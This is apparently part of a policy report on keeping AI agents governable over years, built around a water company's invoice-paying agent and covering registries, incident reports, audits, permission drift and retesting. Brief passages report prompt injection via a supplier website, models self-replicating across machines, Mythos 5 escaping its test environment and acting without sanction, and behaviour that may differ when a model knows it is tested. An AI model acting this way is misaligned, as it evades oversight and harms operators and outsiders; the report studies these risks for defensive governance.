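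- **Control over agents.** People are more likely to use an agent they can control. Developers therefore have a reason to build spending limits, previews of actions, undo functions and monitors.
- **Dealings with websites and other agents.** Websites want to keep out spam but admit paying customers, so they have a reason to adopt ways of identifying agents. Google has already built a protocol for agents to communicate.
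- **Protection from systemic risk.** Few customers choose an agent for its effect on everyone else, so companies will probably provide too little of this. In Chan's example, several businesses use one AI company's agent to manage stock, and an attacker hijacks all of them with a single hidden instruction on a supplier's website.

Companies may also build these systems badly, by neglecting security, favouring their own agents or making it hard for customers to switch. Chan expects security to improve after publicised failures, and had seen no evidence yet of the other two problems. He therefore wants governments to monitor the market but sees little present need for heavy intervention. Only verifying official identities clearly requires a government, because governments issue them. If private systems prove inadequate, he suggests that governments regulate companies, bring them together to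 agree standards, or set up institutions to provide what is missing.

His argument is convincing for features that customers can see and test, such as spending limits. It is weaker for protections they cannot inspect, since most developers publish little about safety. The break-ins of 2026 also provide some of the evidence he was waiting for. Four competing AI companies relied on one testing firm, reportedly without fully agreeing on safeguards. This evidence strengthens the case for common standards and compulsory incident reports, but it does not show that governments should write agent software themselves. Chan warns that governments may lack the skills and that people may avoid government-built systems because they fear surveillance.

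### Should every agent need a registration?

*Law at the Speed of AI* calls for much more government involvement. It argues that technical protocols can show that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. The paper proposes a register of every agent that takes consequential actions. Each entry would link the agent to a person or company and to the documents that define its authority. Banks, suppliers and other agents would refuse to deal with an agent that had no valid entry.

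The register's operator would have to be independent of every company that runs or deploys agents, so that nobody had to rely on a vendor's claims about its own products. A government could run the register at public expense, or it could set standards for accredited operators, which would build and fund their own registers. Those operators would presumably charge fees, which the water company would pay directly or through the price of its agent.

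A rival proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach would make registration more like forming a company. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. A higher tier records its purpose and the responsible deployer, who gains some legal protection in return. The top tier adds a bond, money set aside against possible claims. A company that refused the higher tiers would go without their legal protections, whereas under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* its agent could not trade.

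Criminals will not register their agents, so excluding those agents works only if most honest businesses turn unregistered agents away. A supplier that did so early on would lose legitimate orders from agents not yet registered. The paper notes that registration becomes more useful as the share of registered agents grows, and therefore proposes making it a condition of deployment from the outset.

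Its most alarming example is agents that copy themselves. In a simplified Anthropic test, an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. A register could make it harder for such copies to buy computing power or sell their work, but it would not stop them from taking over machines.

The proposal is meant to avoid reliance on vendors, but for now it would rely on Nooriam, the private company that developed the register's technical protocols and maintains them. The paper suggests that an independent standards body could take over, as happened with the encryption that protects websites.

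Registration seems most worthwhile for agents that could injure outsiders, such as one that controls the chlorine in drinking water. When an agent pays invoices, suppliers mostly need to know which company is responsible for it, and company registers already exist.

### Giving affected people a say

Households have no direct say in any of these arrangements. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting affected people decide how much computing power an agent receives. In each period, people with verified identities spend credits on either keeping the agent running or halting it. The system scores each side by taking the square root of each contribution, adding the roots and squaring the total.

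The voting rule favours broad support over wealth by adding the square roots of each side's contributions and squaring the total. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 credits each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters win by (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 to 36, although the objector contributed more than all of them together. If the supporters' lead is large enough, the chips that run the agent receive a licence for a limited amount of computing. Otherwise the agent stops. An independently certified safety limit overrides any vote.

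Few companies would voluntarily give outsiders a way to switch off their product. Chandra and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could require the scheme for some agents, or that cooperatives could adopt it because their members are also their customers. An AI laboratory could also use a simplified version internally. A cap on liability would give companies a reason to stay within the scheme. The researchers exclude agents that could do irreversible harm, and they have no solution for an agent that manipulates the people voting on it.

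Voting is a poor fit for the water company. Thousands of households with slightly lower bills could outvote the three whose water failed, and the liability cap might then reduce those three households' compensation. They would probably gain more from a right to demand an investigation, or from a consumer representative at the regulator who can see incident records.

### Who pays, and who can refuse

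Other forms of cooperation need fewer new systems. They differ in who bears the burden and who is affected when someone declines to take part.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who can refuse | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Companies that draft and adopt them | Any company, unless a law or a large buyer requires the standard | Its agents may not work with other companies' systems |
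| Shared incident reports | The reporting company, in staff time and reputation | Companies with no legal duty to report | Others may discover the fault through their own losses |
| Market-wide pause | Everyone whose work stops | Operators outside the market's rules | Their agents keep acting while others wait |
| Government identity check | Taxpayers | A deployer that wants to stay anonymous | Suppliers can decline its orders |
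| Public procurement | Taxpayers, if prices rise | Vendors | They lose the contract, and the government has fewer bidders |
| Outside audit | Usually the audited company | The company, if the audit is voluntary | Customers have to rely on its own statements |

**Technical standards** let agents from different companies identify themselves and exchange information. Chan thinks established internet standards bodies could do much of the work of developing them. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents: Cascading Risks, Coordinated Action*, wants public AI safety institutes to lead an open process instead. The internet bodies have more experience getting standards adopted, but companies can afford to send engineers to their meetings more easily than consumer groups can. Public institutes could at least pay for some independent participants.

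Standards for testing agents together are further behind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026 after a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls for test environments where agents encounter other systems, to check for conflict, collusion and manipulation. It also recommends standard agent identifiers, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and incident reporting. Its recommendations are not binding. Every developer would benefit from joint tests, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund them. A government grant or a compulsory fee would solve this.

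**Shared incident reports** can reveal faults too rare for one company to recognise. Suppose a fault affects one action in 300,000. At 10,000 actions a day, the water company would see it about once a month and might dismiss it as a typing error. Across 1,000 similar customers, it would happen about 33 times a day.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has helped leading AI companies agree to share some information. But Chan warns that competition may lead them to share too little, and that independent researchers may not get the data. In October, the White House declared incident reporting mandatory for AI companies, but a fault may first appear in a deployer's records. Deployers would report more willingly if they could do so confidentially, as US pilots can by reporting mistakes to the space agency NASA instead of the aviation regulator. Victims should still be told what happened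 to them.

**Market-wide pauses** already exist in finance. The US securities regulator standardised them after the 1987 stock market crash, and US exchanges now halt trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% below its previous close. An exchange could also pause trading by AI agents alone. Outside finance, no single exchange handles every agent's actions, and no index shows that something has gone wrong.

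De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested one possible trigger. Their monitor compared the overall mix of agents' decisions with the expected mix. It gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. But they designed the simulation so that the mix changed first, which might not happen in a real fault.

A broad pause could also do more damage than the fault. If a full day's pause left each of the software firm's 1,000 customers with 25 hours of urgent work, they would need 25,000 hours of staff time in one day. A narrower pause is usually better. For example, banks could hold payments to recently changed accounts while agents continued to order parts.

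**Government identity checks** would let an agent prove which company it represents. A government would sign a digital statement that a key belongs to a particular company. A supplier could then verify the signature with the government's public key, without contacting the government for each order. This is fairly cheap where a digital identity system exists. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australia's system covers individuals, Singapore's also covers businesses, and the United States has no federal law on digital identity. No identity system in force covers agents, but Vietnam is considering a law that would extend digital identity to software and link it to an owner. The check would prove who the company is, but not that the company had authorised its agent to place the order.

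Public procurement can spread good practice without a new law. If government departments bought only agents with separate credentials, exportable logs and a tested way to halt them, vendors would have a reason to build these features for all their customers. The main risk is that small vendors cannot handle the paperwork, which would leave governments more dependent on the few large suppliers whose failures they most need to worry about.

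### The White House accord

**Outside audits** are central to the most prominent recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Later White House statements refer to xAI as SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, including for unintended access to other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should also assess them. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

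The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines:

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
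| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for adding technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is especially weak because the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could confirm that a company meets them even if they are too weak.

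The accord creates no new legal penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord does mention possible future laws, which gives companies some reason to comply. A broken public promise might also help a regulator or a customer argue that a company misled them.

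Even full compliance would give the water company limited help. The accord covers companies that train and deploy the most capable models, so it would not require anyone to check the software firm's code or the permissions the water company gave its agent. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell platforms for building agents, have not signed it. The accord could still reduce the risk of another summer of undetected break-ins, because it requires several people in each company to look for them.

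### Capture, fragmentation and scarce expertise

Most of these instruments are at risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. AI companies employ many of the people who understand agents, write much of the technical guidance and would choose their own auditors under the accord. Excluding them would produce worse rules, but they should not control the funding for oversight. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, the US Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and funded it through compulsory fees. A similar body for AI could inspect auditors' work and publish serious failings. It would still need protection from lobbying, particularly over its budget and appointments.

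Differing national requirements raise costs for companies that trade across borders. A pump manufacturer that sells in three countries might have to support three identity schemes and report one incident to three regulators in different formats. Large companies can absorb that cost more easily than small ones. But if every agent used the same identity software, a flaw in it could affect all of them, as CrowdStrike's update affected its customers. Governments should therefore agree on common formats for credentials and incident reports but let several suppliers build the software that reads them.

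A lack of expertise in government is the strongest objection to ambitious schemes such as a universal register. Some governments employ capable specialists, as the UK's AI Security Institute shows, but even that institute's test agents took unsanctioned actions on outside systems. Many water, transport and health regulators have far fewer technical staff. They could hire outside experts, though many also work for AI companies.

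Governments can do some useful work with little technical knowledge. Chan recommends that agencies responsible for critical infrastructure collect information on how organisations use AI agents. A water regulator could ask each company which model, cloud provider and software firm its agent depends on, and how long the company could manage without each one. If 40 of 50 companies depended on models from the same laboratory, the regulator could require some of them to maintain a fallback that does not use that laboratory's models. Customers would probably pay for the fallbacks through their water bills, and the regulator would have to judge whether the protection was worth the price.

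## How does control over an agent weaken over the years?

A fallback that works when the regulator approves it may not work five years later, and an agent's other controls can weaken too. One cause is drift, a change in how an agent behaves or what it is allowed to do that nobody decided to make. Controls can also weaken because the staff, suppliers or laws around the agent change. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system designed to be governable can stop being so as it grows, is retrained or moves to a new use, even if nothing in it has failed. The paper therefore treats deployment as the start of the responsibility to govern a system.

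### The supplier replaces the model

A model update can break a control without causing an error. Suppose the software firm's monitor holds a payment whenever the agent's notes contain the words "new bank details". After an update, the model writes "revised remittance information" instead, so the monitor stops holding these payments, and staff may be pleased to see fewer alarms. The bank's payment limit would still work, because it does not depend on the wording of the notes.

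Small risks like this add up. Suppose each quarterly update has a 5% chance of silently breaking a particular control, and nobody retests it. The control survives one update with probability 0.95, and survives five years of updates with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one break is therefore:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of a break per update | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
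|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 19% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 34% | 88% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the updates are independent, so a control that has survived ten updates is no more likely than a new one to survive the next. In practice, some controls are sturdier than others. If half of a company's controls could never break and the other half had a 10% chance of breaking each quarter, the average would still be 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen control breaks within five years would be 44%.

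A broken control also stays broken until somebody notices. If each update had a 5% chance of breaking the control and nobody retested it, the control would be broken for an average of 7.8 of the 20 quarters, or nearly two years.

Even a company that specialises in AI safety can miss a silent failure for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's report, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models. It had not noticed the gap for eleven months.

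Keeping an old model is not always safer, because updates can also correct bad behaviour. For example, Claude Mythos 5's successor stopped trying to get out of its test environment.

### Memory and permissions accumulate

When an agent can't finish a job, an administrator often gives it another permission. Removing that permission later has no visible benefit and might break something, so it tends to stay. Microsoft, which sells software for managing permissions, reported in 2023 that accounts in the cloud systems it examined used only 1% of the permissions they held.

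The danger can grow faster than the number of permissions, because some permissions are harmful mainly in combination, such as changing suppliers' bank details and paying invoices. With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If an agent grows from 12 permissions to 30, the number of pairs a reviewer has to consider rises from 66 to 435.

An agent's memory can make a temporary exception permanent. Suppose a flood damages several pumping stations, and a manager tells the agent to order parts from one supplier without comparing prices. The agent saves the instruction but not the reason. Two years later, it is still buying from that supplier without comparing prices. Its permissions and model may be unchanged, so a review of either would not reveal the problem.

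Accumulated memory is also useful, since it may tell the agent which suppliers deliver late. A company would lose that knowledge if it regularly erased everything, but keeping everything would leave it with more and more notes to check.

### The agent's owner leaves

If the water company's finance director and systems administrator both leave, their successors may know that the agent pays invoices but not why it has a particular permission or which exceptions were temporary. Tang and Saadé warn that an agent may act for someone whose intent is outdated. This is more likely when the agent's owner is gone, because nobody remembers the original intent.

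If the agent uses credentials linked to the administrator's account, closing the account on her last day may stop payments without warning. To avoid this, a manager may leave the account open, but the agent then acts in the name of someone who no longer works there.

A failure at Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, shows how much damage forgotten software can do. According to the US securities regulator's 2013 order, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

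In July 2012, Knight installed code for a new type of order. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, the new orders activated Power Peg on that server. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

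Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight needed emergency investment within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

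Knight's software followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so an agent can become dangerous without changing its own behaviour. The safeguard had been broken for seven years, but this did no harm until an unrelated project activated the function. The water company could have a similar problem if an emergency-ordering agent left over from a past flood still had its credentials and a new maintenance system happened to reuse the code that started the agent.

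### Staff lose the skill to do the work

To work without the agent, the company needs people who can still order parts and pay suppliers by hand. Losing those skills is a different problem from automation bias, which affects how people judge the agent's work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

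The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study cannot show that AI caused all of it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or patient mix could explain part of the difference. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harm is.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill among 13 endoscopists after researchers took away their AI. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.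 The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant change either.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors no longer have AI. Their trial could also have missed a moderate loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and one of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase.

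The water company's clerks could fare worse than either group. The endoscopists examined every patient themselves, with or without AI, but a clerk might go three years without paying an invoice by hand, and new clerks may never have learned how. Clerks who once had the skill might regain it within a few days of practice, but halting the agent leaves about 25 hours of urgent work on the first day.

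### Other systems come to depend on the agent

As more work comes to rely on an agent, halting it costs more, so managers have reason to halt it less often. In the agent's first year, suspending payments for an hour costs £200 and ignoring an alarm costs about £1,900 on average, so the duty manager should suspend payments when an alarm sounds. By the fourth year, the maintenance schedule and contractor bookings also rely on the payment records, and the same suspension costs £3,000, so she should let the agent run while she investigates. The stop control still works as well as before, but the company needs stronger evidence of a problem before using it.

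Dependence also makes it harder to add safeguards. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, everything it observably does will have somebody depending on it, whatever its documentation promises. For example, the water company's agent may always finish counting stock by five in the morning, although nobody asked it to, and a second agent may rely on this when it starts booking contractors at six. If the company then requires a person to approve the count, the figures will not be ready until staff arrive, and the second agent will book contractors for repairs that lack parts.

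### The supplier closes or raises its prices

A customer that cannot easily leave a supplier has little power to refuse new terms. In a 2024 lawsuit, the telephone company AT&T said that Broadcom had proposed to raise its yearly bill by 1,050% after buying VMware, whose software ran about 75,000 of AT&T's virtual machines. Broadcom disputed AT&T's claims, and the companies later settled. A regional water company would have much less bargaining power than AT&T, which is one of the largest companies in the United States.

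Suppose the water company pays £20,000 a year for its agent, and moving to a competitor would cost £90,000 in new connections, testing and training. Spread over three years, that is £30,000 a year. If the competitor also charges £20,000, the software firm can raise its price to almost £50,000 before switching would save the water company money. The firm could use the same advantage to reduce the notice it gives before replacing the model, or to charge extra for detailed logs. So a company can lose control over its agent through a contract renewal, even when the agent works perfectly.

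A supplier can also go out of business. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to help customers build applications, had raised more than $400 million before it became insolvent in 2025. If the water company's software firm closed, the agent might stop immediately, or it might keep running with nobody to repair security faults. Investigators could also lose access to the release records and old versions they need to explain a past payment.

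A company that builds its own agent avoids some of this risk, but it then relies on a few employees who understand the code, and they can leave too.

### Laws and public expectations change

The law may no longer suit an agent even if the agent has not changed. Engin and colleagues give the example of a government that buys a fraud-detection system and later builds and runs one itself. The government used to supervise a supplier but must now answer for its own decisions, so rules written for suppliers no longer fit. If the water company took over its agent's code from the software firm, it would similarly gain control of updates but lose a supplier it could hold responsible for faulty ones.

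Rules can become looser as well as stricter. After the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI, a company that had already paid for logging and trained overseers might have been tempted to cut both.

Public expectations can change faster than the software or the law. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many because of shortfalls shown by accounting software called Horizon. The High Court found serious faults in the software in 2019, but most of the convictions still stood when a television drama about the case caused public outrage in January 2024. Parliament overturned hundreds of them by statute that May. An agent's log that a regulator accepts today might likewise become unacceptable after a scandal at another company.

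### Safety assessments expire

Whether a company's safeguards are good enough depends partly on what its agent's model can do. Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report.

METR reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than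 the public evidence suggested.

A model may not cause a disaster because it is unable to, because it has no tendency to try, or because safeguards stop it. Good safeguards and training can carry over to the next model, although somebody has to check that they do, but inability does not, because developers are trying to make each model more capable. If the water company leaves an administrator's password in a file because its agent's current model is not skilled enough to find and use it, the next update could give the agent that skill, even though nobody has changed the file.

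Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review concerns catastrophes, so it provides little evidence of how often an agent will pay the wrong supplier.

METR's other reviews suggest that assurance based on a model's limited capability can weaken quickly. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to sabotage people's work, and judged the risk low partly because the model was not very capable. By early 2026, models were passing most of Anthropic's tests for working autonomously, so those tests could no longer show that a model was below a dangerous level. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's judgement that the risk from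 automated research was very low then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think this was adequate support.

Outside testers have the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

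It is hard to say how long an assessment will remain valid. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. An assessment that relies on what a model cannot do should at least name the model, and a deployer should treat the assessment as out of date when that model changes.

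### Is it easier to keep control early on?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and systems depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma would explain why a water company might give its agent broad access in the first year and find that access very hard to remove in the fifth.

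The history of internet routing partly supports this. The Border Gateway Protocol was introduced in 1989 without a way to verify routes. In 1997 one provider's faulty announcements disrupted traffic across much of the internet, and by 2000 researchers had published a secure version of the protocol. In 2011 the organisations that allocate internet addresses began to offer signed records of which network may announce which addresses. These records first covered half the routes in the main routing table in May 2024, 27 years after the 1997 disruption.

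Ignorance only partly explains the delay. The computer scientist Radia Perlman had published a thesis in 1988 on how networks could keep working when some routers send false information, but network operators had little reason to pay for security that mostly protected other people. A deployer might likewise understand an agent's risks from the start and still not pay to reduce them.

Late change was also possible where one organisation could make it without waiting for others. A network can sign records for its own addresses and keep using the old protocol. A more thorough standard from 2017 verifies the whole path that a route takes, but it needs the networks along that path to take part, and hardly any have adopted it. The dilemma therefore describes shared systems better than it describes a company's own settings. The water company can lower its payment limit in any year, but changing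 how thousands of companies' agents prove their authority to one another could take decades. Tang and Saadé's warning about early design choices is likewise most convincing for choices that many organisations share.

### Control can also grow

People have often gained control over a complex technology as they used it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft became more automated over the same period. But airlines had advantages that most deployers of agents lack, including independent investigators and decades of shared accident reports.

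Some controls on agents are improving too, including short-lived credentials and the standards for them. A deployer also learns about its own agent. After two years, the water company knows which suppliers' invoices cause mistakes and what a normal week of payments looks like, and could use this to set tighter limits than it could have at the start.

Organisations can also correct bad practices after an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the July tests in which agents took unsanctioned actions on outside systems. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The UK's AI Security Institute routinely gave models open internet access in its cyber tests at the time, but no longer does.

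Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but it is unclear how much control this represents. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. The water company's agent may become safer with its next update if the cause was training, but if it was test awareness, the agent may behave worse with real invoices than it did in any test.

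## What would it take in practice to keep an agent governable for a decade?

A model update, a resignation or a new contract can weaken the water company's control over its agent, so the company has to keep checking that control for as long as it uses the agent. Official guides describe what to check, but the company has to decide how often to check and who is responsible.

### Two official guides

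Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, describes the framework as a "living document". IMDA published an updated version on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The January version already recommended gradual roll-outs, monitoring and training to preserve people's skills, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Much of what IMDA added in May also concerns the period after an agent is launched, such as how to review changes to it and tell whether its human reviewers are still paying attention.

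The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (July 2026) is Canada's edition of the guide that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May.

| | Singapore's framework | The security agencies' guide |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Decide whether the task suits an agent, limit its tools and permissions, test whole workflows and roll it out gradually | Choose low-risk tasks, model likely attacks, restrict access and increase autonomy in phases |
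| Afterwards | Monitor the agent, audit its human reviewers, review changes according to risk, remove unneeded identities and preserve manual skills | Compare the register with the agents actually running, audit changes in permissions, check the agent's goals against an approved baseline and reduce its autonomy after failures |

The guides differ on how much risk is acceptable. The security agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks, which probably excludes paying suppliers. IMDA accepts agents in riskier work if people approve the important steps, and one of its case studies describes an agent that runs a company's payroll.

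Neither guide sets intervals for repeating its checks or covers how to leave a supplier or retire an agent. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, fills some of these gaps. It covers systems that control physical equipment such as pumps, so its advice applies directly to an agent that adjusts the chlorine in drinking water, but only by analogy to one that pays invoices.

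### A programme for the water company

The water company could turn this advice into eight duties, each with one owner. The intervals and hours are rough estimates for a company with one important agent, and the company should adjust them after the first year.

| Duty | How often | Owner | Measure | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | At every change, with a monthly check | Systems administrator | Share of running agents whose named owner still works there | 36 |
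| Expiring permissions | Renewal every 90 days | Finance manager | Minutes to revoke a permission | 20 |
| Retests | Before every model change | Head of IT | Share of planted faults caught | 160 |
| Drift checks | Weekly | The agent's named owner | Days until somebody explains an alert | 52 |
| Shutdown drills | Twice a year | Operations manager | Share of urgent jobs finished by hand | 80 |
| Readable logs | Always on, with a monthly sample | Internal auditor | Share of sampled actions traced to a person | 60 |
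| Supplier exit plans | Yearly | Procurement manager | Working days needed to switch | 60 |
| Re-approval and retirement | Every three years, or when the task ends | Board | Retired credentials that still work | 32 |

### Registering agents and renewing their permissions

A company cannot control an agent it does not know about. TechInformed cites a survey published in April 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. A security vendor commissioned the survey, so the figure may be too high, but unknown agents are evidently common.

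Each entry in the water company's register should list the agent's purpose, owner, deputy owner, model and permissions. CISA also recommends listing whatever relies on the AI, which here would include the maintenance planners' spreadsheet and the agent that books contractors. The company should register each agent product once and apply that entry to every running copy.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any unregistered agent. When an owner resigns, a successor should have to accept responsibility for the agent before the owner's last day. If nobody does, the agent could lose permission to make payments and change settings until somebody accepts it.

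An agent's permissions should expire unless a person renews them. For example, a company's decision to let an agent pay invoices should have an end date, even if the tokens the agent uses to make the payments are already short-lived. If the finance manager forgets to renew the permission, the agent loses it and somebody complains, whereas the agent would keep a permanent permission that she had forgotten.

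Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy firm in IMDA's case studies, already does something similar. Its human resources director issues the payroll agent a new authorisation before each monthly run. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

Even careless renewals can remove most unneeded permissions. Suppose the finance manager notices and removes only half of the remaining unneeded permissions at each 90-day renewal. After four renewals, (½)⁴ or about 6% would remain. The real share would probably be higher, because a permission she overlooked once is easy to overlook again. A list of permissions the agent has not used since the last renewal would help her notice more of them.

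Expiry can also cause accidents. If every permission lapsed on the same bank holiday, the agent would stop when few people were at work. The company should spread out the renewal dates, send warnings two weeks ahead and let a duty manager grant one short extension. Temporary instructions in the agent's memory, such as an order to skip price comparisons during a flood, should expire too.

### Retesting when the model changes

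The water company's contract should require the software firm to give 30 days' notice of a new model, so the company can test it before using it, and to keep the old model available until the tests are finished. IMDA also recommends reviewing an agent after changes in its tools, business setting or performance, or in the law. A small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light review, but a new model or more autonomy needs a full one.

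The tests should include old invoices with known answers, forged messages with new bank details, and payments above the agent's limit. They should cover the controls as well as the agent.

Retesting can greatly reduce the time a control stays broken. Without retests, a control with a 5% chance of breaking at each quarterly update is broken for an average of nearly two years out of five. Suppose a retest before each update catches 80% of broken controls, and the company repairs them before the update goes live. If the misses are random, a later retest will probably catch what an earlier one missed, and the average falls to about three weeks. If the tests always miss the same fifth of faults, the average is about six months. The company should therefore add new test cases each time instead of running the same tests for ten years.

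### A worked drift check

Retests catch only announced changes. The company can also compare what its agent does each week with what it did when the company last approved it, to catch changes that nobody announced.

Suppose 90% of the agent's approved actions were reads, 9% were writes and 1% were payments. In a later week's log, the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. At 10,000 actions a day, payments have risen from about 100 a day to 500.

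The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a new set of shares has moved from an old one:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the new share of each type of action, *q* is the old share, and Σ means adding up the results. *D* is zero if the shares are identical.

| Type of action | Old share *q* | New share *p* | *p* ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.094 |
| Writes | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.077 |
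| Payments | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.080 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

Payments contribute more than writes, although their share rose by fewer percentage points, because they increased fivefold.

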